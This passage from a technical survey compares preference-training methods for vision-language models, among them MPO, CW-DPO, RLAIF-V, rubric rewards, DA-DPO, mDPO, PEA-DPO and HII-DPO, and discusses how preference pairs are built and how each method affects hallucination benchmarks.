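MPO beats SFT in every row, and after MPO the model scores higher with CoT than without it on all four tests. The contribution of the preference part varies a lot. On M3CoT, SFT alone accounts for 10.8 of the 22.2 points gained with CoT. On MathVista, where the gain is best known, SFT accounts for 7.4 of the 10.2 points, so most of the gain comes from imitating good answers, and learning from bad ones adds 2.8 points. M3CoT is also the most favourable test for MPO, because MMPR draws partly on its training questions.

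The benefit was different on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are in a picture. Before training, writing out its reasoning lowered the model's score by 4.0 points. After SFT it still lowered the score by 2.5 points, but after MPO it raised the score by 1.1. The model seems to have learned something from the rejected answers that it did not learn from good examples alone.

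MPO also improved the larger model, InternVL2-76B, raising its score from 65.4 to 82.0 on M3CoT, from 67.5 to 70.9 on MathVista, and from 23.7 to 37.7 on the version of MathVerse that puts the whole problem in the image. It gained more than the 8-billion-parameter model on five of the nine tests and less on the other four, including M3CoT and MathVista. Wang and colleagues write that the larger model benefited more and take this as a sign that the method scales, but the results show only that MPO still helps at the larger size.

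MMPR contains no text-only examples, but the model's average score across 13 text-only tests rose slightly after MPO. It was 62.1 before training, 62.0 after SFT and 63.0 after MPO. Two tests account for most of the increase. The score on TheoremQA, a set of university-level science problems, rose from 15.6 to 20.8, and the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, rose from 52.3 to 56.4. Wang and colleagues attribute the IFEval gain to how they built the preference pairs, in which answers without a clear final result counted as rejected. Six of the 13 scores fell after MPO, with the largest drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 73.2 to 71.0.

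### Preference training dynamics in vision-language models

MPO keeps the DPO loss unchanged and adds other losses to counteract it. Another approach is to weaken the push against rejected answers once it stops being useful. *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Cai et al., 2026) applied this idea to Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open multimodal model.

DPO weakens its updates as the margin grows, through the factor $\sigma(r_l - r_w)$, but Zhang and colleagues argue that this happens too slowly. When $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$ is between about 0.8 and 0.99, the rejected answer may already be very unlikely, yet DPO keeps lowering its probability, which shifts probability toward the model's most likely output. The declining pair from the worked example falls in this range, at 0.88.

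Their method, CW-DPO, has two stages. The first is SFT with a mild penalty on slightly wrong answers, which stops once those answers are unlikely enough. The second is DPO with a cooling weight $w_c$ on the rejected answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_w - w_c\,\Delta_l)\big), \qquad w_c = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar\ell_l - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the two log-ratios, $\bar\ell_l$ is the rejected answer's average log-probability per token, $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ is the level below which an answer counts as easy to reject, and $\tau$ controls how gradually $w_c$ changes. If $w_c$ has fallen to 0.1 for the pair with log-ratios −10 and −30, the bracket becomes $-10 + 3 = -7$ and the loss rises from 0.127 to 1.10. The large drop in the rejected answer's probability no longer makes up for the drop in the chosen answer's, so the loss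 pushes the policy strongly to raise the chosen answer's probability again.

Mouiche and Bahi use almost the same technique in text models. On Pythia-410M, the log-probability of chosen answers fell by 11.90 without it and rose by 1.17 with it. The technique also reduced the margin between chosen and rejected answers from 14.45 to 8.48.

Zhang and colleagues created rejected answers for training by having GPT-4o make small changes to accurate image captions, such as replacing "men" with "women". After plain DPO, the model often put more than 80% of the probability on a single next token, compared with 50 to 60% after CW-DPO. The average mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy also rose from 0.12 to 0.25. On COCO, a captioning test, CW-DPO scored 142.6 on the CIDEr measure of agreement with human captions, against 136.9 for DPO and 136.5 for SFT. On MMMU, a test of university-level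 questions with images, CW-DPO scored 74.6%, while DPO scored 71.1%, slightly below SFT's 71.8%. These scores are averages over five runs.

The cooling weight explains only a small part of the gain. Replacing it with a constant lowered the COCO score by 1.1 points, whereas leaving out the first stage lowered it by 5.0. Zhang and colleagues did not include MPO as a baseline, and they acknowledge that their analysis centres on captioning. Captions are about a sentence long, but the repetition in InternVL2 appeared in long chains of thought, where nobody has yet compared a cooling weight with an SFT loss.

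## How preference pairs are made: MMPR and its alternatives

A model trained on preference pairs learns from whatever separates the chosen answer from the rejected one. If chosen answers are more accurate but also tend to be shorter or differently worded, the model may learn the length or the wording instead. Early multimodal datasets were small and relied on people to judge or correct answers. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025), a survey, lists 1,400 examples for RLHF-V and 10,000 for LLaVA-RLHF. MMPR, the dataset used for MPO, has about 3.25 million pairs, which an automated pipeline built from existing question sets.

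### Sorting solutions by their final answer

About 2.5 million of these pairs come from questions with a known answer, in science, mathematics, chart reading and reading text in images. Wang and colleagues had InternVL2 models write up to 32 solutions to each question, with instructions to end each one with a final answer in a fixed format. Solutions that match the known answer become chosen answers, and those that are wrong or lack a clear final answer become rejected ones. Each question yields at most 15 pairs.

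One question asks for the total on a restaurant receipt. Both solutions add up the three dishes and get 29.70 Malaysian ringgit. The chosen solution gives this as the total, while the rejected one gives the cash payment of 30.00 instead. Most of the rejected solution is correct, but the DPO loss lowers the probability of all of it.

Some rejected solutions are repetition loops. In a chart example, the solution repeats the same sum until it reaches the length limit. Plain DPO caused repetitive collapse even though pairs built this way can include such loops as rejected answers.

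Matching works only when a correct answer has one recognizable form. This part of the data therefore excludes general visual questions and document questions. Their reference answers are often a single word or phrase, so matching would mark a synonym or a correct full sentence as wrong.

A correct final answer can also follow from bad reasoning. In one of the team's own examples, the diagonals of a quadrilateral meet at O, and the task is to find the perimeter of a triangle with a corner at O. The chosen solution includes the claim that O bisects both diagonals because they intersect there. Diagonals bisect each other in parallelograms but not in quadrilaterals in general, and the question's text doesn't mention a parallelogram. The solution still counts as a good example because it reaches the expected answer of 14.

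Multiple-choice questions make it more likely that a solution with unrelated reasoning reaches the right answer. A model that guesses among four options gets about 8 of 32 solutions right, enough to fill all 15 pairs with such reasoning. Wang and colleagues do not estimate how common these pairs are, but they do not seem to outweigh the useful ones. Accuracy kept rising as the number of pairs built from M3CoT's 7,861 training questions increased from 10,000 to 100,000, reaching 78.9 with CoT.

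### Completing an answer without the image

The other 750,000 pairs come from open-ended prompts, for which the pipeline has no answer to match. Here Wang and colleagues treat every answer from InternVL2 as a chosen answer. To make the rejected one, they delete the second half and have InternVL2-8B finish the text without the image. They call this Dropout Next-Token Prediction (Dropout NTP). If $j$ is the point of the cut and $\pi_0$ the model before preference training, the pair is

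$$y_w = (y_{<j},\, y_{\ge j}), \qquad y_l = (y_{<j},\, \tilde y_{\ge j}), \qquad \tilde y_{\ge j} \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{<j})$$

The last expression omits the image $v$, so the model generates the rest of the answer from only the question and the answer's first half.

For a photograph of a pizza, the chosen answer lists cherry tomatoes, artichokes, melted cheese and a green sauce that may be pesto. The rejected answer also lists the tomatoes and artichokes, but adds green peppers, Kalamata olives and onions. The pair is useful because the added toppings are plausible, and only the picture shows that they are wrong.

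The method assumes that the completion without the image is worse. That should hold on average, but nothing checks it for individual pairs. Another published example asks whether two magnets attract or repel. Both answers place the left magnet's north pole on the left and conclude that the magnets repel. The chosen answer gives the right magnet the same orientation, which would put opposite poles next to each other and make the magnets attract. The rejected answer gives it the opposite orientation, which fits the conclusion. The chosen answer must therefore be wrong about the picture or the conclusion, but training still raises its probability.

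A model could also use length as a shortcut for telling chosen responses from rejected ones. On average, the chosen response is longer in the Dropout NTP pairs (211.4 tokens against 171.2), but the rejected one is longer in pairs where the question has a known answer.

Wang and colleagues also varied the prompts. Some ask the model to give relevant background knowledge or describe the image before reasoning, so that the half of the response kept after truncation contains more facts and the completion is not absurdly bad. Others ask the model to link each object it mentions to a region of the image. Leaving out the answers to all these prompts lowered the LLaVA-Bench score from 76.7 to 71.4 and the MMVet score from 56.2 to 54.6. The score on M3CoT, a reasoning benchmark, barely changed, going from 79.2 to 79.5.

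### RLAIF-V: checking one claim at a time

*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds preference pairs by checking answers claim by claim, whereas Dropout NTP never evaluates an answer. It samples several answers from the same model with the same prompt and settings, so the answers share a style and differ mostly in content. A language model splits each answer into separate factual claims and turns each claim into a yes/no question. For example, "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?" An open multimodal model then takes the image and each question and assigns probabilities to "yes" and "no".

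Each answer starts at zero and loses one point for every claim for which "no" is more probable. When two answers have different scores, the higher-scoring one becomes the chosen answer, and the team keeps at most two pairs per prompt. This scoring favours answers that make fewer claims, since a description with ten claims and one error scores lower than one with two claims and no errors. To counter this, the team drops pairs whose chosen answer is too short, until the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers differ by less than one word.

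Splitting the answers into claims made a large difference. With LLaVA-NeXT 34B as the checker, human evaluators agreed with 96.7% of the pairs, compared with 66.7% when the same model scored whole answers against a long list of criteria. (A pair of equally good answers counts as agreement, so both figures are somewhat generous.) The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on each set and used Object HalBench to measure how many of its detailed image descriptions mentioned an object that wasn't there. The rate was 54.5% before this training, 53.1% after training on the whole-answer scores, and 20.6% after training on the claim-based scores.

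The checker does not have to be stronger than the model being trained. OmniLMM 12B went from 19.4% to 4.5% over four rounds of checking its own answers.

Another test suggests that the source of the chosen answers matters. When Yu and colleagues replaced the chosen answers in one of their datasets with more accurate, human-written corrections, the trained model's hallucination rate rose from 10.1% to 25.7%. They suspect that the model learned to recognize the human style. If so, this is a reason to take both answers from the same model, as RLAIF-V does throughout and MMPR does within the InternVL2 family. *MiniCPM-V* (2024), the report on a family of small open models, describes using the RLAIF-V method with Llama-3 8B to split the answers.

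### Changing only the rejected answers

Wang and colleagues compared Dropout NTP with RLAIF-V, POVID, STIC and SeVa. They kept the prompts and chosen answers from RLAIF-V and changed only the rejected answers. According to *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024), POVID produces rejected answers by corrupting existing ones. STIC gets them from damaged images or misleading prompts, and SeVa gets them from distorted images. The table gives the results for InternVL2-8B. Lower is better except for the MMHal-Bench score.

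| Source of the rejected answers | MMHal-Bench, answers (%) | MMHal-Bench score | Object HalBench, answers (%) | Object HalBench, objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 40.6 | 3.3 | 18.4 | 8.7 |
| POVID | 38.5 | 3.4 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| STIC | 37.5 | 3.5 | 9.4 | 5.3 |
| SeVa | 39.6 | 3.4 | 9.1 | 4.6 |
| Dropout NTP | 31.3 | 3.6 | 7.6 | 4.1 |
| RLAIF-V | 32.3 | 3.5 | 7.3 | 3.9 |

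RLAIF-V and Dropout NTP are practically tied. On the 96 questions of MMHal-Bench, the gap between 32.3% and 31.3% is one answer. The other three methods are within three answers of the untrained model on that test, although all three help on Object HalBench.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' training data. Open multimodal models train on text-only data and clean images, but rarely on damaged images, so their answers to damaged images are much too bad to be instructive. When given no image, they write normal, plausible text.

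Dropout NTP also uses fewer tokens than RLAIF-V, because it generates only one continuation, while RLAIF-V splits an answer into claims and checks each one. On M3CoT, Dropout NTP used 571.2 tokens per pair, compared with 992.7 for RLAIF-V. At that rate, it would save about 316 million tokens over 750,000 pairs.

However, the chosen answers in this test had already passed RLAIF-V's claim check, while those in MMPR's open-ended pairs are unchecked. The result is good evidence that image-free completions make useful rejected answers, but it doesn't show that unchecked answers make equally good chosen ones.

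In the same setup, the position of the cut matters. Keeping half of the answer gave 7.6% on Object HalBench, keeping a quarter gave 9.3%, and keeping three quarters gave 11.6%. Wang and colleagues think that an early cut makes the rejected answer too obviously worse, and that a late cut leaves the two answers nearly the same.

### Human ranking in MM-RLHF

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, argue that models still miss subtle differences between answers and that people should do the ranking. They grouped a pool of 10 million examples by image similarity and sampled about 30,000 questions on images, video and safety. Strong models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2-VL-72B, wrote the answers. More than 50 annotators worked for two months, scoring each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, ranking the answers, and writing down their reasons. Eight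 experts checked the quality of their work. Questions with long answers took over eight minutes each on average.

The result is 120,000 pairs, so MMPR is about 27 times larger. For some of these pairs, the human annotators did more than rank answers. If every answer to a question was poor, they wrote a correct one, and if several were equally good, they put deliberate errors into one.

Human rankings can cover qualities that an answer key can't, such as safety and open conversation. After training on this data, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's average rate of unsafe behavior in tests fell from 40.2% to 13.9%, and its win rate on WildVision, a test of open conversation, rose from 15.2% to 37.2%. Mathematics improved much less, and the MathVista score with CoT rose from 59.1 to 61.6. The training also used a modified DPO loss and an added SFT loss, so these results do not isolate the effect of the data.

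The written reasons helped train a reward model. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a reward model put all the answers to a question in the right order. A model trained only on which answer won did so about 50% of the time. Learning to write the annotators' reasons before scoring added 5 points, and learning from versions that GPT-4o had expanded added 17. When the model received the human reasons at test time, it reached about 90%. The test has only 170 pairs, but this increase suggests that finding what is wrong with an answer is much harder than scoring it afterwards.

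### Scoring with rubrics

A rubric supplies part of that analysis in advance. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), a separate group at Huawei, create a checklist for each question and image. They start from questions on which four open models disagree. Several frontier models each draft a checklist, and another step merges the drafts and keeps the items that most of them contain. The final pool has 300,000 questions with rubrics, which other developers could reuse for other models.

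Each item has a criterion, a reference answer and a weight $w_k$ from 1 to 3. Essential items cover what the question asks, and additional items cover intermediate steps or further facts. A judge model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, gives each item a credit $s_k$ of 0, 0.5 or 1. It does this three times, and the median counts. The answer's reward is

$$r = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

One question shows a table of 11 marbles and asks for the probability of drawing one that is not red. The essential item, with weight 3, is the result 4/11. Two additional items, each with weight 1, are the total of 11 marbles and the count of 4 that are not red. A correct solution earns 5 points. A solution earns 1 point if it gets the total right but misidentifies the red marbles and so reaches 8/11.

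The rubric can also rank answers that would score the same against an answer key. For a photograph of three planes, "three" earns 3 points, and an answer that also names each aircraft earns 6. These two answers would not form a training pair, because a rejected answer must fail at least one essential item or get half credit on two. A chosen answer must get full credit on all essential items, except that one may get half credit, and it must not contain repetition loops. The two rewards must also differ by more than a set minimum. From the remaining pairs, the pipeline takes the four with the largest differences, using no answer more than twice.

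The researchers compared this with sorting by final answer, which is how most of MMPR was made. They sampled 32 answers per question from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, built pairs with each method, and trained the same model on each set with DPO.

| Pairs built by | AI2D | ChartQA | M3CoT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 84.10 | 82.32 | 77.00 | 81.14 |
| Final answer | 78.53 | 75.48 | 73.45 | 75.82 |
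| Rubric | 85.95 | 83.02 | 79.11 | 82.69 |

Sorting by final answer made Qwen3-VL worse on all three tests, even though the pairs were its own fresh answers. By contrast, InternVL2-8B's M3CoT score rose by more than 15 points after plain DPO on pairs of this kind. Their starting scores, 57.0 for InternVL2-8B and 77.0 for Qwen3-VL, may explain the difference, since a weak model gains a lot from learning which answers are wrong, while a strong one has less to gain and can be harmed by noise in the reasoning. The training settings also differed, so the result is a reason for caution about final-answer sorting on strong models but doesn't refute the method in general. It is also unclear how much of the rubric's advantage comes from the criteria and how much from the extra rules for choosing pairs.

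The team tested those rules with two ablations on its own broader benchmark. The full method scored 61.01, compared with 58.36 without the requirements on essential items and 59.34 without the limit on reusing answers. The untrained model scored 59.48.

The judge still makes mistakes. In one published example, the question is whether a door is open, and the judge gives half credit for an item about a second building that the answer never mentions. Rubrics raised this judge's average accuracy from 71.73% to 74.83% across five tests of agreement with known preferences.

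Yu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL on MMPR, whose answers came from InternVL models. Plain DPO converged slowly. SFT on the chosen answers followed by DPO gave the lowest final loss and ranked the most pairs correctly. MMPR is therefore likely to work best for InternVL models, and developers of other models might get better results by rerunning the pipeline with their own model than by downloading the existing pairs.

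### Weighting pairs by difficulty

*DA-DPO* keeps the same pairs but changes how much weight each one gets in training. It assumes that automatically built datasets contain many easy pairs, where the rejected answer is plainly wrong, and that DPO overfits to them.

The method estimates difficulty with two existing models and no further training. CLIP, which pairs its image encoder with a text encoder, measures how well each answer fits the image, and the difference between the two answers gives a gap $c$. A multimodal model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, provides a second gap $m$, the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers. A large gap in favour of the chosen answer marks an easy pair. After converting both gaps to a scale from 0 to 1, written $\hat c$ and $\hat m$, the method combines them into a multiplier:

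$$\hat\beta = 1 + \frac{a_c\,\hat c + a_m\,\hat m}{a_c + a_m}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat\beta\,(r_w - r_l)\big)$$

Here $a_c$ and $a_m$ are the shares of training pairs that each model ranks correctly, and $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the DPO rewards. The multiplier is near 1 for the hardest pairs and near 2 for the easiest.

Because easy pairs get the larger multiplier, the method learns from them faster at first and then nearly stops, while hard pairs keep contributing. A pair whose log-ratios differ by $\Delta$ has a gradient weight of $\hat\beta\beta\,\sigma(-\hat\beta\beta\Delta)$. With $\beta = 0.2$, as in the experiments, the weight starts at 0.2 for an easy pair and 0.1 for a hard one. Once $\Delta$ passes about 4.4, the hard pair has the larger weight, and at $\Delta = 10$ the weights are 0.007 for the easy pair and 0.024 for the hard one.

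The modified loss in MM-RLHF similarly increases $\beta$ for pairs with a large gap, here between reward-model scores. Zhang and colleagues describe this as giving clear pairs more influence, whereas *DA-DPO* describes it as giving easy pairs less. Both descriptions fit the formula above, but at different stages of training.

The experiments used 180,000 pairs from an earlier dataset, BPO, whose rejected answers come from weakened images and from errors that a language model inserted. The next table shows the share of hallucinated answers on AMBER and accuracy on SEED-Bench, a test of general image understanding.

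| Model | Test | Before | DPO | DA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | AMBER | 36.4 | 35.7 | 28.0 |
| | SEED-Bench | 66.1 | 57.8 | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | AMBER | 33.9 | 45.7 | 32.2 |
| | SEED-Bench | 67.5 | 53.5 | 61.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | AMBER | 70.4 | 59.0 | 51.8 |
| | SEED-Bench | 75.8 | 73.7 | 75.6 |

DA-DPO beats plain DPO in every row. On SEED-Bench it mainly limits the drop in score, since no model ends up above where it started. Deleting easy pairs did not work as well, evidently because they still carry useful information. With 10%, 25% or 50% of them removed, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored between 50.3 and 52.2 on SEED-Bench, below plain DPO on the full set.

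The researchers split the data into quarters by difficulty and ran plain DPO on each quarter separately. When they used the multimodal model to measure difficulty, training on the hardest quarter led to more hallucinations on AMBER (35.4%) than training on any other. They suspect that some of these pairs are mislabelled, including some whose rejected answer is correct. An automatic pipeline is also more likely to misorder two answers that are hard to tell apart.

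This may be why large differences worked best in the rubric experiments. Choosing the pairs with the largest reward differences gave 61.01 on the Huawei team's benchmark, compared with 60.76 for random pairs and 59.96 for those with the smallest differences. A large rubric difference means that a judge found specific errors in one of two answers by the same model, whereas a large gap in DA-DPO can come from an inserted error that any model would notice. The first kind of pair is more reliable than the second, which is merely easy, but a method that measures only the size of the gap cannot distinguish them.

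## Losses that compare images: mDPO and its successors

DPO compares two answers to the same question about the same image. If the wording alone shows which answer is better, the model can lower its loss without using the image. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *mDPO* by training Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open multimodal model, on 10,000 preference pairs from the Silkie dataset, once with the images and once without. Ordinary DPO raised the model's MMHal-Bench score from 2.11 to 2.28 on a scale of 0 to 6. DPO without images did about as well, or slightly better.

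A gain of 0.17 on 96 questions is small, so the result could also mean that neither version learned much. Silkie's answers come from 12 different models, whose styles may reveal which answer is better. Pairs whose answers come from the same model and have the same first half, like those from Dropout NTP, should contain fewer such clues. But DPO failed to improve as the team added more Silkie pairs, which suggests a shortage of data wasn't the problem.

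### How text alone can satisfy DPO

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, split the model's preference into a text part and an image part. Let $\ell(v,y)$ be the amount by which seeing image $v$ raises the log-probability of answer $y$:

$$\ell(v,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x,v)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

The gap between the chosen and rejected answers is then

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x,v)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x,v)} = \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}}_{\text{text part}} + \underbrace{\ell(v,y_w) - \ell(v,y_l)}_{\text{image part}}$$

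DPO rewards growth in the total, and the text part can supply all of it.

Feng and colleagues call the resulting failure visual insensitivity and prove two statements about it. If the gap is nearly the same for a good image and a damaged one, the image part must also be nearly the same, because the text part doesn't depend on the image. If the damaged image also gives the model almost no information about either answer, the good image can hardly help it choose between them. Both statements follow from the definitions in a line or two. They describe the failure precisely but don't predict when training will produce it.

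Feng and colleagues provide some direct evidence. They took 200 images, removed important content from each, and compared LLaVA's internal vectors for the original and edited versions. The two sets of vectors largely overlapped, both before and after DPO.

### mDPO's three losses

mDPO adds a comparison in which only the image changes. Write $r(v,y)$ for the DPO reward, which is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of answer $y$ given image $v$. With $v_w$ the original image and $v_l$ a damaged copy, the losses are

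$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(v_w,y_w) - r(v_w,y_l)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(v_w,y_w) - r(v_l,y_w)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(v_w,y_w) - \delta\big), \qquad \delta = 0$$

mDPO minimizes their sum. The first is the usual DPO loss. The second trains the model to give the chosen answer a higher reward with the original image than with the damaged one, which by default is a random crop covering less than 20% of the picture. The third pushes the chosen answer's reward above zero, so that the answer doesn't become less likely than it was before training. It is the chosen-answer half of MPO's quality loss, but its threshold stays at zero and cannot follow the rewards down.

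Suppose a photograph shows a toaster and a kettle on a kitchen counter. The chosen answer names both, and the rejected answer adds a sink. One model learns from the text that shorter lists tend to win, while another learns to check the picture. The table gives possible log-ratios for each model and the losses for $\beta = 0.1$.

| | Learned from text only | Learned to use the image |
|---|---|---|
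| Log-ratio, chosen answer, original image | +10 | +10 |
| Log-ratio, rejected answer, original image | −10 | −10 |
| Log-ratio, chosen answer, damaged image | +10 | −10 |
| DPO loss | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Image loss | 0.693 | 0.127 |
| Anchor loss | 0.313 | 0.313 |

The DPO loss does not distinguish between the models. The text-only model's image loss stays at its starting value of 0.693 because changing the image does not affect the model's answer. For this model, the image loss also has a gradient on the chosen answer about four times as large as the DPO loss does (0.050 against 0.012 per unit of log-ratio), so further training mostly changes how the model uses the image.

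### What mDPO improved

Wang and colleagues trained Bunny and LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same 10,000 pairs with DPO and with mDPO. For the three hallucination tests, the table shows the percentage of answers with at least one hallucination. The last column shows how many of the objects in the AMBER images the model mentioned.

| Model | Training | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench (%) | Object HalBench (%) | AMBER (%) | Objects mentioned (%) |
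|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | Before | 2.11 | 58 | 43.0 | 64.9 | 75.6 |
| | DPO | 2.28 | 56 | 44.3 | 58.9 | 74.1 |
| | mDPO | 2.96 | 42 | 27.0 | 37.7 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Before | 2.19 | 57 | 54.7 | 34.7 | 51.8 |
| | DPO | 2.14 | 65 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
| | mDPO | 2.39 | 54 | 35.7 | 24.5 | 52.4 |

mDPO beats DPO on all four hallucination measures in the table for both models. Part of Bunny's improvement may come from describing less, since its responses include fewer of the objects in the image.

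Nearly half of Bunny's gain over DPO on MMHal-Bench comes from the 12 questions that contain a false statement about the picture, where the score rose from 1.50 to 4.17. This fits the purpose of the method, because a model that relies on the text will accept the false statement. The score on questions about attributes such as colour fell slightly, from 3.25 to 3.08.

The image and anchor losses work much better together than apart. Adding the image loss alone to DPO raised Bunny's score by 0.22, and the anchor alone raised it by 0.08, but adding both raised it by 0.68. This is likely because the image loss, like DPO, depends only on a difference. A model can satisfy it by making the chosen answer less likely with both images, as long as the probability falls more with the damaged image, and the anchor discourages this. Adding a second anchor that pushes the rejected answer's reward below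 zero made no clear difference.

### Are damaged images too easy to tell apart?

Cropping an image or adding noise to it leaves obvious traces. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) argues that these changes often destroy so much of the picture that the model can learn a shortcut. Images generated from a false caption or retrieved from a collection can also differ too coarsely from the original to teach the model about details.

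A model can take the shortcut by becoming more confident in any answer whenever the picture looks clean. Replacing the damaged image with the original might then raise the log-probabilities of the toaster-and-kettle answer and the answer with the sink by 20 each. The image loss would be low, since it only uses the chosen answer, but the picture would still contribute nothing to the choice between the answers.

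Experiments partly support the objection. In the mDPO tests, Bunny hallucinated in 40.7% of its Object HalBench answers when trained with unrelated pictures as the rejected images, compared with 27.0% when trained with small crops. *MCM-DPO* (2025), which trains models to write image descriptions for web pages, also reports that rejected images closer to the original generally work better. When the rejected images were made by adding noise, results were best at 700 noise steps and worse when the noise was much weaker or stronger.

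However, a completely black image works surprisingly well, even though its damage is extremely easy to spot. It beat random crops on three of the four text-similarity measures in *MCM-DPO*. Feng and colleagues compared ways of damaging the image for LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that black images gave an MMHal-Bench score of 2.90, compared with 2.69 for crops and 2.47 for rotated images. One explanation is that the damaged image must no longer support the chosen answer. A rotated photograph still shows the same objects, so the loss lowers the probability of an answer that is still true.

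One approach uses several damaged or different images per example. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) selects images that differ in meaning from the original and also differ from one another, then trains the model to rank the original first. The ranking uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to longer rankings. Three methods from 2026 change the image more deliberately.

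### PEA-DPO: hiding the part that matters

Feng and colleagues make 30 copies of each image, each with a random mask covering 9% of it. They use CLIP to compare each copy with the original, and the least similar copy becomes the rejected image. Since every mask has the same area, low similarity should mean that the mask covers something important. In the comparison of damage methods above, this method had the best MMHal-Bench score, 3.03.

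The loss combines an answer comparison and an image comparison, as in mDPO, but drops the anchor and the reference model. Let $a(v,y)$ be the average log-probability per token of answer $y$. The version used in the experiments is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\, 1.5 - [a(v_w,y_w) - a(v_w,y_l)]\big) + 0.2\,\max\big(0,\, 4.5 - [a(v_w,y_w) - a(v_l,y_w)]\big)$$

Each part of the loss stops widening its gap once the gap reaches the target. The image target of 4.5 is very demanding because the chosen answer's tokens must be, on average, about 90 times less likely when 9% of the picture is hidden, even though much of what the answer describes may still be visible.

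On LLaVA-1.5-7B, PEA-DPO cut hallucinated answers on Object HalBench to 4.3%, compared with 35.7% for mDPO. On AMBER, the figures were 10.3% and 24.5%. Much of this lead probably comes from better data. Feng and colleagues trained PEA-DPO on 22,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, whose claim-by-claim checking already produces strong results, while the mDPO model was trained on Silkie. In the same table, the released RLAIF-V model, which was trained without image comparison, scored 16.0% on Object HalBench.

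The model trained with both losses scored 3.02 on MMHal-Bench, and the models trained with only one scored 2.44 and 2.81. The paper's labels do not make clear which loss produced which of the two lower scores, so the image comparison's contribution is uncertain.

PEA-DPO also made the model more cautious, reducing the share of AMBER objects it mentioned from 51.0% to 46.7%. The model's score fell from 35.3 to 33.4 on MMMU, the test of university-level questions, but rose by 2.5 points on MMStar, a general test whose questions depend on the image.

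### HII-DPO: removing an object from its usual scene

Models often mention a sink in a bathroom or a train on a railway because the two usually go together. *HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) builds images that exploit this tendency. An object detector finds an object and the pipeline masks it, repeating both steps until the detector no longer finds it. The model then describes the altered picture ten times. If at least five descriptions mention the missing object, the picture counts as a hallucination-inducing image.

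The preference pairs come from the model's own descriptions of these images. Both answers in a pair start with the same text, then diverge at one sentence. The chosen sentence mentions only objects that the detector can find, and the rejected one includes at least one it can't. HII-DPO trains on the pairs with the ordinary DPO loss, so it compares two answers under one altered image. The altered image makes the text-based guess wrong, which removes the shortcut without an extra loss.

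This also avoids a theoretical problem with image comparisons. In the derivation of DPO, the term $\beta \log Z(x,v)$ cancels because both answers share a prompt and an image. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that it doesn't cancel between two different images. The correct margin in the image loss would be

$$r(v_w,y_w) - r(v_l,y_w) + \beta\log\frac{Z(x,v_w)}{Z(x,v_l)}$$

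The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so leaving it out changes the weight of each example's gradient but not its direction. For instance, if the missing term were 2, the correct weight at the start of training would be 0.12 rather than 0.5. mDPO's image loss is therefore better understood as a useful training signal than as a consequence of the RLHF objective.

Yang and colleagues tested HII-DPO on LLaVA-1.5 and built a benchmark, MOH, from about 800 altered images that mislead several models. SENTINEL, in the table below, is an earlier method that also uses sentence-level pairs. For the last row, they added the altered images to SENTINEL's data but used them as mDPO does, as the rejected side of an image comparison. TextVQA measures accuracy on questions about text in images, and ScienceQA measures accuracy on science questions. All other columns show hallucination rates, so lower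 is better.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench | AMBER | MOH, yes/no questions | MOH, descriptions | TextVQA | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 52.7 | 35.5 | 52.2 | 68.6 | 58.2 | 66.8 |
| mDPO | 30.7 | 27.5 | 50.7 | 53.2 | 47.3 | 67.3 |
| SENTINEL | 5.5 | 14.6 | 38.3 | 38.8 | 58.2 | 69.2 |
| HII-DPO | 4.0 | 13.5 | 28.1 | 18.8 | 58.2 | 68.6 |
| SENTINEL with image comparison | 1.5 | 6.7 | 13.5 | 8.6 | 57.5 | 67.9 |

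HII-DPO performs much better than mDPO, but only slightly better than SENTINEL on the two standard tests. Its large lead on MOH is less surprising, because the same pipeline made the benchmark and the training images, though from different photographs. On the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, HII-DPO's rate on the yes/no questions was 43.8%, versus 39.4% for Re-Align, a method that compares images.

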